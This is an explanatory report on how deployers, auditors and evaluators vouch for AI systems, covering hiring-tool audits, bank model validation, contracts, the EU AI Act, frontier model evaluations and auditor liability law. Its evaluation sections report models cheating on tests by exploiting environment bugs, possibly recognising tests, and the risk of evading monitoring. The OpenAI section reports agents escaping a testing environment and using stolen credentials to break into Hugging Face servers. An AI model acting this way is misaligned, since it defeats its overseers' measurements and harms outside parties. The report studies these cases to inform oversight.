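On 10 November Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. In them, the company argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

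The agency argument relies on the wording of employment statutes, so it would not automatically help a patient sue the maker of an AI medical assistant, though a patient who sues for negligence does not need it.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is meant to produce evidence before anyone sues. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. Penalties run from $500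 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Most employers lease these tools, but the duty falls on them because the city has power over local employers and not over vendors based elsewhere. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) notes that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data or the system's inner workings. The city's rules do little to solve this. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they largely leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

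Wright and colleagues tested whether employers were complying by having 155 students look for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results and contacting the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 candidate notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test, so two companies with identical software can reach different answers. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds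 no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that it is exempt or is ignoring the law.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios fell below the 0.8 threshold. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study by Groves and colleagues, said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail it. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A bad result can help people suing for discrimination, so an employer's lawyers may see the city's fine as the smaller risk. Selective publication creates the same problem here as it did with the developer that ran ten tests and published one.

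The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department.

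Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells help with such audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audit or the independence of the auditor. So there were problems even among employers that had published something. The city department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations.

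Together, the two reviews suggest that an audit commissioned by a deployer gives weak assurance when the deployer decides whether it needs one, chooses the auditor and can withhold a bad result with little consequence. An outside audit of a hospital's medical assistant would have the same weaknesses if the hospital commissioned it on those terms.

### Model validation in banks

Banks have long used their own staff to check models, including ones they bought. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough authority to force changes. In practice, large banks set up validation teams separate from the staff who build and use the models.

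Validators examine the theory and data behind a model, monitor whether it still works as conditions change, and compare its predictions with what happened. The 2011 guidance applied to vendors' models too. Banks were to ask the vendor for test results and evidence of how it had developed the model, and to have a plan in case the vendor withdrew it. If the vendor kept the design secret, the bank was to rely more on its own tests of the model's outputs. A hospital could copy most of this by giving the power to switch off the assistant to a team outside the department that bought it.

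Internal reviewers under pressure can approve a flawed model. In January 2012 JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new risk model that ran on manually updated spreadsheets, one of which contained a formula error. The model roughly halved the reported risk of a portfolio that later lost more than $6 billion.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge, but the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They also left generative AI and AI agents out of its scope because the technology is changing quickly. A bank that buys a chatbot built on a large language model therefore has a well-tested method it can borrow, but the guidance does not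 cover the chatbot.

### What contracts pass on

Validators can ask for a supplier's test results, but whether they get them depends largely on the contract. The contract also determines who bears the loss if something goes wrong, mainly through warranties, caps on liability and indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses from certain claims, such as lawsuits by third parties).

Standard terms favour the supplier. According to figures from the contract-analysis company TermScout, which Stanford's CodeX centre published in 2025, 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38 percent capped the customer's. In their standard business terms that year, OpenAI and Anthropic disclaimed any warranty that outputs would be accurate and generally limited their liability to about a year's fees. Both promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed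 someone's intellectual property, but neither made a comparable promise for claims over bad medical advice.

Suppose the hospital pays $200,000 a year for the assistant, and a patient who followed the assistant's advice wins $3 million from the hospital. Under a cap of one year's fees, the hospital could recover at most $200,000 from the supplier. Asking patients to sign a waiver probably wouldn't protect the hospital either. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from negligence that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission.

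A large hospital group can negotiate a higher cap on the supplier's liability and an indemnity against patients' claims. For vouching, it is just as important to secure access to complete logs, the supplier's full test results, notice before any change to the model, and time to test the new version before patients use it. Without these terms, the hospital could not keep even its modest statements about the model up to date.

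### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some of these good practices into legal duties for deployers of high-risk systems. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents
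- keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Public hospitals and some other deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using certain systems. A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties mostly concern things a deployer can see and control, so a hospital could honestly certify that it had met them.

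Most of these duties have yet to start. They were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed in May 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and emergency triage of patients. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. Some narrower duties already apply. The requirement to give staff a sufficient understanding of AI took effect in February 2025, and the duty to disclose deepfakes followed in August 2026.

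A hospital can also take on much heavier duties by accident. If it puts its own name on a high-risk assistant or substantially modifies it, the hospital becomes the provider under the Act and must sign the declaration that the system meets the law's requirements. If the hospital has only changed the name, a contract can leave these duties with the original maker. Otherwise, the maker must generally cooperate and give the hospital the information and technical access it needs to sign for a model it did not train.

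## What do outside auditors and evaluators vouch for today?

A hospital that cannot measure the medical assistant's harm rate, and does not want to rely on the maker's claims, can ask what an outsider has checked. The maker might send a test report, a certificate or an audit opinion. A salesperson could call any of these an independent audit, but they support different conclusions.

| Document | What the outsider examines | Who signs | What the reader may conclude |
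|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | A model or system, under the conditions of the test | The evaluator, such as METR or a government institute | The system did or did not do certain things in those tests |
| Certificate | An organisation's policies, controls and records, sometimes with tests of a product | A certification body or accounting firm | The organisation met a written standard when the auditor looked |
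| Audit opinion | A developer's claim and the evidence for it | The reviewer | A qualified outsider agrees or disagrees with the claim, with a stated degree of confidence |

Software companies of every kind hold certificates because business customers ask for them. Frontier developers also obtain test reports on their main models. Outside opinions on these developers' safety claims are new and rare.

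### Test reports on frontier models

METR, a non-profit evaluator, is funded by donations, though developers give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they bill for usage. In June 2026, it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final version and to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it produces before answering, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire.

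METR does not consider any of its estimates of the model's time horizon robust, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, which is beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

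METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also focused more on what the model could do than on what it tended to do. It warned that ordinary pre-release evaluations cannot establish whether models are learning to evade their developer's monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

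METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on METR to provide.

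With that warning, METR made clear that it was not vouching for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its report is still useful evidence, particularly about the cheating, which METR saw for itself.

Apollo Research, another safety group, had early access to the same model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that the model's output referred to being tested far less often than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. That result doesn't show whether the model detected fewer tests or just wrote about them less. METR saw the model reason a good deal about the test environment.

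Governments also run tests. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI says the UK institute ran some of its tests of hacking ability on simulated networks. In these tests, the institute gave the models internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and left out the classifiers that normally screen for cyberattacks.

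Those conditions suit a capability claim, because the institute wants to know what a model can do without restrictions, but they don't suit a claim about safeguards. A bank that wants to know how often the public version would help a hacker needs a test with the classifiers on.

OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended work in which evaluators apply their own methods. But developers control much of the access evaluators get and the terms they work under. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier AI had no more access than an ordinary user. Those who got more usually signed confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, that let the developer influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators published. Developers also frequently updated their systems without giving evaluators access to reassess them. Some system cards mentioned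 outside evaluators without naming them, so readers could not ask them what they had done.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

US companies routinely ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which gives an accounting firm's opinion on the supplier's description of its own controls. The report is formally an attestation, though buyers treat it as a certificate. The firm judges the controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every report covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity". In a Type 1 report, the firm assesses the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

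Nobody accredits firms specifically for SOC 2. State boards license the accountants, and under the AICPA's peer-review programme another firm inspects their work every three years. Suppliers generally commission a new report each year because their customers expect one.

Suppose the maker of the medical assistant has a clean Type 2 report, meaning that the accountants found its controls well designed and working. One control might require a manager to approve every software change after testing. The accountants pick 25 of the year's changes and look for a test record and an approval for each. One of the 25 is a new set of instructions that leads the assistant to tell patients with chest pain to lie down and wait. If the file contains a completed test and a manager's approval, the control worked as described, and the accountants have nothing to report. They don't check whether the test could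 have caught the bad advice. Their opinion would be the same whether the assistant gave seriously harmful advice in 1 conversation in 100,000 or 1 in 100.

SOC 2's processing integrity category covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. It works well for payroll software, where every payslip has a right answer. For a chatbot, somebody would first have to define an accurate answer, and the accountants' opinion would still cover the company's controls, not the chatbot's rate of bad advice. A SOC 2 report can be more useful as groundwork for an audit of that rate. If the company has sound controls over its logs and software versions, an auditor has less reason to fear that someone deleted the worst conversations or swapped the model halfway through.

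ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an AI standard for organisations. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. A certification body reads the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller annual audits in between. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, assess the certifiers. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what the certifiers' auditors must know about AI. Accreditation is optional, so a buyer has to check whether the certifier has it.

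Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a company whose model gives poor advice can meet it by assessing the risks, making someone responsible for them, acting on its findings and keeping records. Buyers can easily mistake the certificate for an assessment of the product, so the international rules for certifiers forbid clients from putting the certification mark on a product.

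The AIUC-1 standard comes closest to covering how an AI system behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI systems, launched it in 2025. It applies to AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. Auditors review the company's policies and controls, and testers attack the agent to try to draw out harmful answers, made-up facts and leaked data. The certificate lasts a year, but testers must repeat their tests at least every quarter. The start-up both writes the standard and approves the auditors, the first of which was Schellman.

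Quarterly attacks on the real product are clearly better than an annual review of paperwork. They still could not support the medical assistant's advertised rate, because that would take hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations rather than attacks. A hospital could reasonably conclude that the tested version of the assistant had resisted a known set of attacks within the past three months.

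### Opinions on a developer's claim

An outside opinion starts with a written claim from the developer. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic showed the unredacted report, dated 11 February 2026, and other material to METR (2026), which published its review a month later.

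METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, which would make good results less informative, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an auditor who had to sign before release would not have.

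In May, METR (2026) assessed another Anthropic claim, that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own test results and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff's use of the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no.

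A headline saying that METR had endorsed Anthropic's risk assessment would have been accurate but left out most of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also states that it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that already existed by then.

An evaluator can also build its own argument, which is a broader task than reviewing the developer's. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of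 agents running on their own without people knowing.

The terms of publication were better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR kept editorial control. METR also stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could not check that statement, but they knew METR had seen the missing material. Similarly, in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

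Both kinds of assessment require an invitation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public-interest mission, may request an outside review of its risk reports. The commentator Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An opinion based on three weeks of remote testing should carry less weight than one based on a year inside the company. Accountants already distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers and state what the auditor would still be assuming at each level. Their feasibility estimates date from January 2026.

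| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Can the auditor rule out deception by the company? | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks of remote access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a little non-public information | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | No | Yes, with early pilots complete |
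| AAL-2, moderate | Months of deeper access; samples of training and test logs; safety documents and incident records; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | No, but the auditor can catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to models, training data and safety-related internal messages, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Mostly, but not if the company tampers with the monitoring or several parties collude | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
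| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several separate teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Yes, within those assumptions | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assume that heavy investment begins soon. Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

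The medical assistant's maker could run ten tests and publish only the one clean result. An AAL-1 auditor would probably read the published test, hold some conversations with the assistant, and report finding nothing that contradicted the claim. An AAL-2 auditor would sample the test logs and repeat some of the company's tests, which would give them a good chance of discovering the other nine. If the maker had run those nine on a separate system and told the staff involved to keep quiet, the AAL-2 auditor could also miss them. An AAL-3 auditor could look at any system and read the relevant messages, so the maker would need a much more elaborate deception.

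This makes the lower levels better protection against mistakes than against lies. They add competence and some independence to the developer's own statement, but they still depend on the developer's honesty, which the hospital was trying not to rely on. They can still be worth buying, since a company can sincerely believe in a badly designed test, and an outsider who repeats it may find the flaw.

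Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* appears to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its evaluators saw internal models and non-public evidence at four companies, which is more than AAL-1 requires. But an AAL-2 audit takes months or longer and includes repeating a sample of the company's own tests. The scale is a proposal and no official body awards its levels, so an evaluator who claims one is rating its own audit.

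### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An auditor who wants to know how a company really makes decisions has to talk to staff who feel free to answer. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 made this harder.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the material they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation.

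OpenAI gave its account a week later (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not specify what the three had done.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without giving further details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also warned that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni believes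 that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can legitimately fire someone who gives away trade secrets, and METR had already published its investigation, so OpenAI had not shut it out. But OpenAI's remaining employees don't know what the three shared that crossed the line. If an employee is unsure whether answering an evaluator's question could end their career, the safest course is to share less. The evaluator may never learn what it missed, because a cautious answer can look complete.

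Whistleblower law offers limited protection to employees who share information with outside evaluators. California's SB 53 protects employees who raise certain dangers with the authorities or with people inside the company who can act on them, but it doesn't extend this protection to disclosures to a private evaluator. Evaluators have their own confidentiality rules to reassure developers. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. These rules protect the developer's secrets once they reach METR, but not the employee who shared them. A written agreement between the developer and the evaluator could protect employees if it listed what they may discuss and barred the developer from punishing anyone who stayed within the list.

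On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of evaluations inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. With that access, evaluators could open many of the documents themselves and would depend less on staff to decide what was safe to share.

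## When does an auditor pay for a wrong opinion?

Better access makes an outside opinion more likely to be right, but a hospital also needs to know who pays if the opinion is wrong. Suppose the maker of the medical assistant pays an audit firm $400,000, and the firm signs an opinion that version 4.1 gives seriously harmful advice in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. The true rate is 5 in 100,000, but the firm measured 0.5 because its automated grader missed nine out of ten harmful answers. The firm never had physicians check a sample of the grader's work.

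Anyone who sues over that opinion would probably claim negligent misrepresentation, the same legal wrong for which Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's statement. In most US states, the claimant has to prove that:

- the auditor made a false statement of fact
- the auditor had no reasonable ground for believing it
- the auditor meant the claimant, or a group that includes the claimant, to rely on it
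- the claimant did rely on it, and reasonably
- the claimant suffered a loss as a result.

A careful auditor who turns out to be wrong therefore owes nothing. Financial auditors know roughly what counts as careful. According to the California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), a leading decision on auditors' liability, one common guide to auditing standards ran to more than 1,000 pages and a guide to accounting principles to more than 500. AI auditors have nothing similar. Langenbucher points out that "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled meaning comparable to an accountant's "materiality". So in court, each side would hire an expert to say whether a competent auditor would have checked the grader against physicians.

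Courts also tend to treat predictions as opinions rather than facts, so an auditor who certifies last year's harm rate takes a bigger legal risk than one who writes that the rate will plausibly hold next year.

### Who may sue besides the client

The maker can sue the audit firm under their contract. The hospital has no contract with the firm, and courts have disagreed for about a century over how much that matters.

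In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Company certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that depended on borrowed money. The accountants knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to lenders, and they supplied 32 numbered copies. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but people at Stern had falsified the books, and the company was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company that nobody had mentioned to the accountants, lent Stern money relying on one copy. It made its last three loans, totalling $165,000, a few weeks before Stern went bankrupt.

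In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), the New York Court of Appeals set aside a jury's verdict that the accountants had been negligent. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* explains that only the client could sue over an "honest blunder". But the court let Ultramares pursue a claim for fraud, so an auditor who signs an opinion without really believing it can still owe damages to people other than the client.

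Cardozo had to distinguish this case from *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), in which a bean seller asked a public weigher to certify a load's weight to the buyer. The court let the buyer recover for the wrong certificate because the purpose of the weighing was to inform the buyer. In 1985 the New York court turned the distinction into a test. The accountant must have known the report's particular purpose and which party would rely on it, and must have done something to link itself to that party, such as meeting with them.

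More US courts had adopted a looser rule by 1992, from section 552 of the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute. Under section 552, an auditor is liable to a limited group of people if the auditor knows the client will give them the opinion for a particular kind of transaction. An auditor who knows the client wants a $50,000 bank loan is liable to whichever bank makes the loan, even if the client named a different one. But an auditor who agreed that only one bank would see the report owes nothing to other lenders. An auditor who does a routine annual audit for no stated purpose generally owes nothing to any lender, even though lenders commonly read such audits.

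In 1983, New Jersey's Supreme Court went further and allowed claims by anyone who received the accounts from the client for a proper business purpose, if the auditor should have expected them to. The court argued that wider liability would make auditors more thorough, and that auditors could buy insurance and pass on the cost. Few other states followed, and New Jersey's legislature largely reversed the rule in 1995.

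The California court rejected the New Jersey approach in *Bily*. Arthur Young had given a clean opinion on the 1982 accounts of Osborne Computer, a portable computer maker, and had delivered 100 copies of the opinion. The accounts showed a profit of $69,000, but the investors' expert later calculated a loss of more than $3 million and identified over 40 deficiencies in the audit. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended warning Osborne's board about weak controls, but the auditor's superiors did not warn the board. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983.

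A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence but rejected their claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that auditors owe a general duty of care only to their clients, so the investors lost the award. Non-clients can still sue for negligent misrepresentation if they meet the section 552 test.

The court's reasons apply unevenly to AI audits. It noted that auditors depend on records the client controls, yet may be the only solvent defendant left when the client fails. Their liability can therefore far exceed their fault. That fits the medical assistant's auditor if the maker is a start-up, but not if it is one of the largest developers. The court also thought investors and lenders could protect themselves by contract. A hospital group could do so by hiring its own auditor, but a patient could not. The court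 expected wider liability to make audits scarcer and more expensive without making them more accurate. Scarcity is a serious concern for AI audits because few people are qualified to do them.

The justices also contrasted an audit opinion, which involves judgement at every stage, with the weight of a load of beans, which anyone can check. A harm rate falls between the two. Another team can repeat the count once the parties have fixed the system's version, the patients, the definition of harm and who judges it. A precise claim is therefore more useful to the hospital but also easier to prove false, which gives an auditor a reason to stay vague.

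British law is close to section 552. Caparo Industries bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical company, and then took it over, relying on accounts that showed a pre-tax profit of £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that Fidelity had in fact lost more than £400,000. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, even though it was already a shareholder when it bought more shares. A legally required audit was meant to help shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to help any of them decide whether to buy more shares. If a law required an AI audit only to inform a regulator, a hospital that used the opinion to choose a product could lose a suit against the auditor for the same reason.

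Whether the auditor owes the hospital a duty of care therefore depends on how the hospital came to have the opinion:

| How the hospital got the opinion | New York | Section 552 | New Jersey, 1983 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor discussed the report with the hospital and sent it a copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The maker told the auditor that twelve named hospitals would use the report to decide whether to buy, but the auditor had no contact with them | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
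| The maker ordered a general-purpose report and later gave it to the hospital | No | No | Yes |
| The hospital got a copy from another hospital | No | No | Probably not |

### Experts named in an offering document

Investors who buy shares in a public offering have a much easier claim. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 covers false statements in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells securities to the public. Investors can sue accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement" in the document, but only if the expert agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of it, or a report used with it.

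An expert sued by an investor has to prove that they investigated reasonably, believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to believe it. The medical assistant's auditor would have to explain why nobody checked the grader. The investor does not have to prove that the expert was careless and usually does not have to show that they relied on the expert's report.

Section 11 could apply if the maker went public and its registration statement named the audit firm, with the firm's consent, as having certified the harm rate. A court would first have to decide whether AI auditing is a profession that gives authority to a statement. The firm could avoid the risk by refusing consent. Investors can recover no more than the amount of the offering, and the California court noted in *Bily* that this cap lets auditors estimate their exposure in advance.

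### When the loss is an injury

Courts are more willing to let strangers sue when a careless statement causes physical harm. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman bought shoes with *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval and slipped on her kitchen floor while wearing them. She alleged that the shoes were dangerously slippery on vinyl and that the magazine had tested them carelessly or not at all. A California appeal court let her sue Hearst, the publisher, for negligent misrepresentation. It reasoned that Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit and had presented itself as independent and better informed than shoppers. But the court rejected strict liability, under which Hearst would have had to pay even if it had been careful.

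The highest court in Massachusetts made the same distinction in *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998), which appears in the Harvard teaching text *Economic Harm*. The court applies ordinary negligence principles when a professional's mistake injures a third party, but not when it only costs them money.

The shopper in *Hanberry* had relied on the seal herself, but under section 311 of the Second Restatement, an injured person can sometimes sue even if somebody else relied on the false information. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), school districts had written glowing references for an administrator despite knowing of complaints of sexual misconduct. Another district hired him, and a student there said he had assaulted her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the districts that had recommended him, although she had never seen the references. A patient whose hospital trusted an audit opinion could make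 a similar argument.

The European litigation over breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) involved far more victims. PIP, a French company, secretly used industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had assessed PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU law, on the implants. PIP collapsed in 2010, so patients sued the certifier.

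One German patient argued that TÜV Rheinland would have uncovered the fraud if it had made unannounced visits or looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. As Langenbucher recounts, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine implants or check a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if evidence suggested a device might not comply. The court agreed that the certification rules existed to protect patients, but it left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages from a careless certifier.

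Germany's Federal Court of Justice cleared TÜV Rheinland later that year, holding that it could rely on PIP's documents. French courts eventually took the opposite view. An appeal court cleared the certifier in 2015, but France's highest court annulled that decision in 2018. A Paris appeal court then found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021, which allowed thousands of women to seek compensation in France.

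EU rules now require certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits, but the revised Product Liability Directive does not apply to certifiers. The AI Act requires its certifiers to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher thinks this insurance is more likely to cover claims by developers than claims by injured people.

The German ruling would help an auditor that a developer had deceived. If the maker of the medical assistant hid nine bad tests, the audit firm could argue that it had no duty to look for fraud. The firm could not make that argument about the faulty grader, because it chose the grader itself.

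### Four claims against the medical assistant's auditor

The maker has the simplest claim because it hired the firm. It could seek the cost of withdrawing version 4.1 and refunding customers, and would probably recover something. The firm would argue that the maker should have known its own product better than any outsider. If the maker's managers had deceived the firm, the claim would probably fail in New York, where the state's highest court held in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010) that a company generally cannot recover from its auditor for a fraud its own managers committed.

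A hospital that the maker had named to the auditor as an intended reader would have a good claim under section 552. It would have to show that it would have refused the product, or paid less, if it had known the true rate. But its loss might be only part of a $200,000 annual fee, and a lawsuit with expert witnesses could easily cost more than that. A hospital that found the opinion on the maker's website would probably lose.

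A venture fund that bought shares privately would be in much the same position as Osborne's investors, and its claim would probably fail unless the auditor knew the maker would use the opinion to raise money. An auditor that expects hospitals to use its report when choosing a product has not accepted the risk of a $50 million investment. Someone who bought shares in a public offering would probably win if the registration statement named the auditor as an expert, because the auditor would struggle to prove it had investigated reasonably.

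An injured patient could plausibly argue that the auditor owed them a duty, since serious injury was the risk the audit measured. Unlike the investors in *Bily*, patients also cannot protect themselves by contract. In the California Supreme Court's *Beacon Residential etc. Assn. v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* (2014), a homeowners' association sued architects over designs that allegedly made homes unsafe. The court let the case proceed even though the architects had no contract with the buyers, partly because home buyers are poorly placed to protect themselves.

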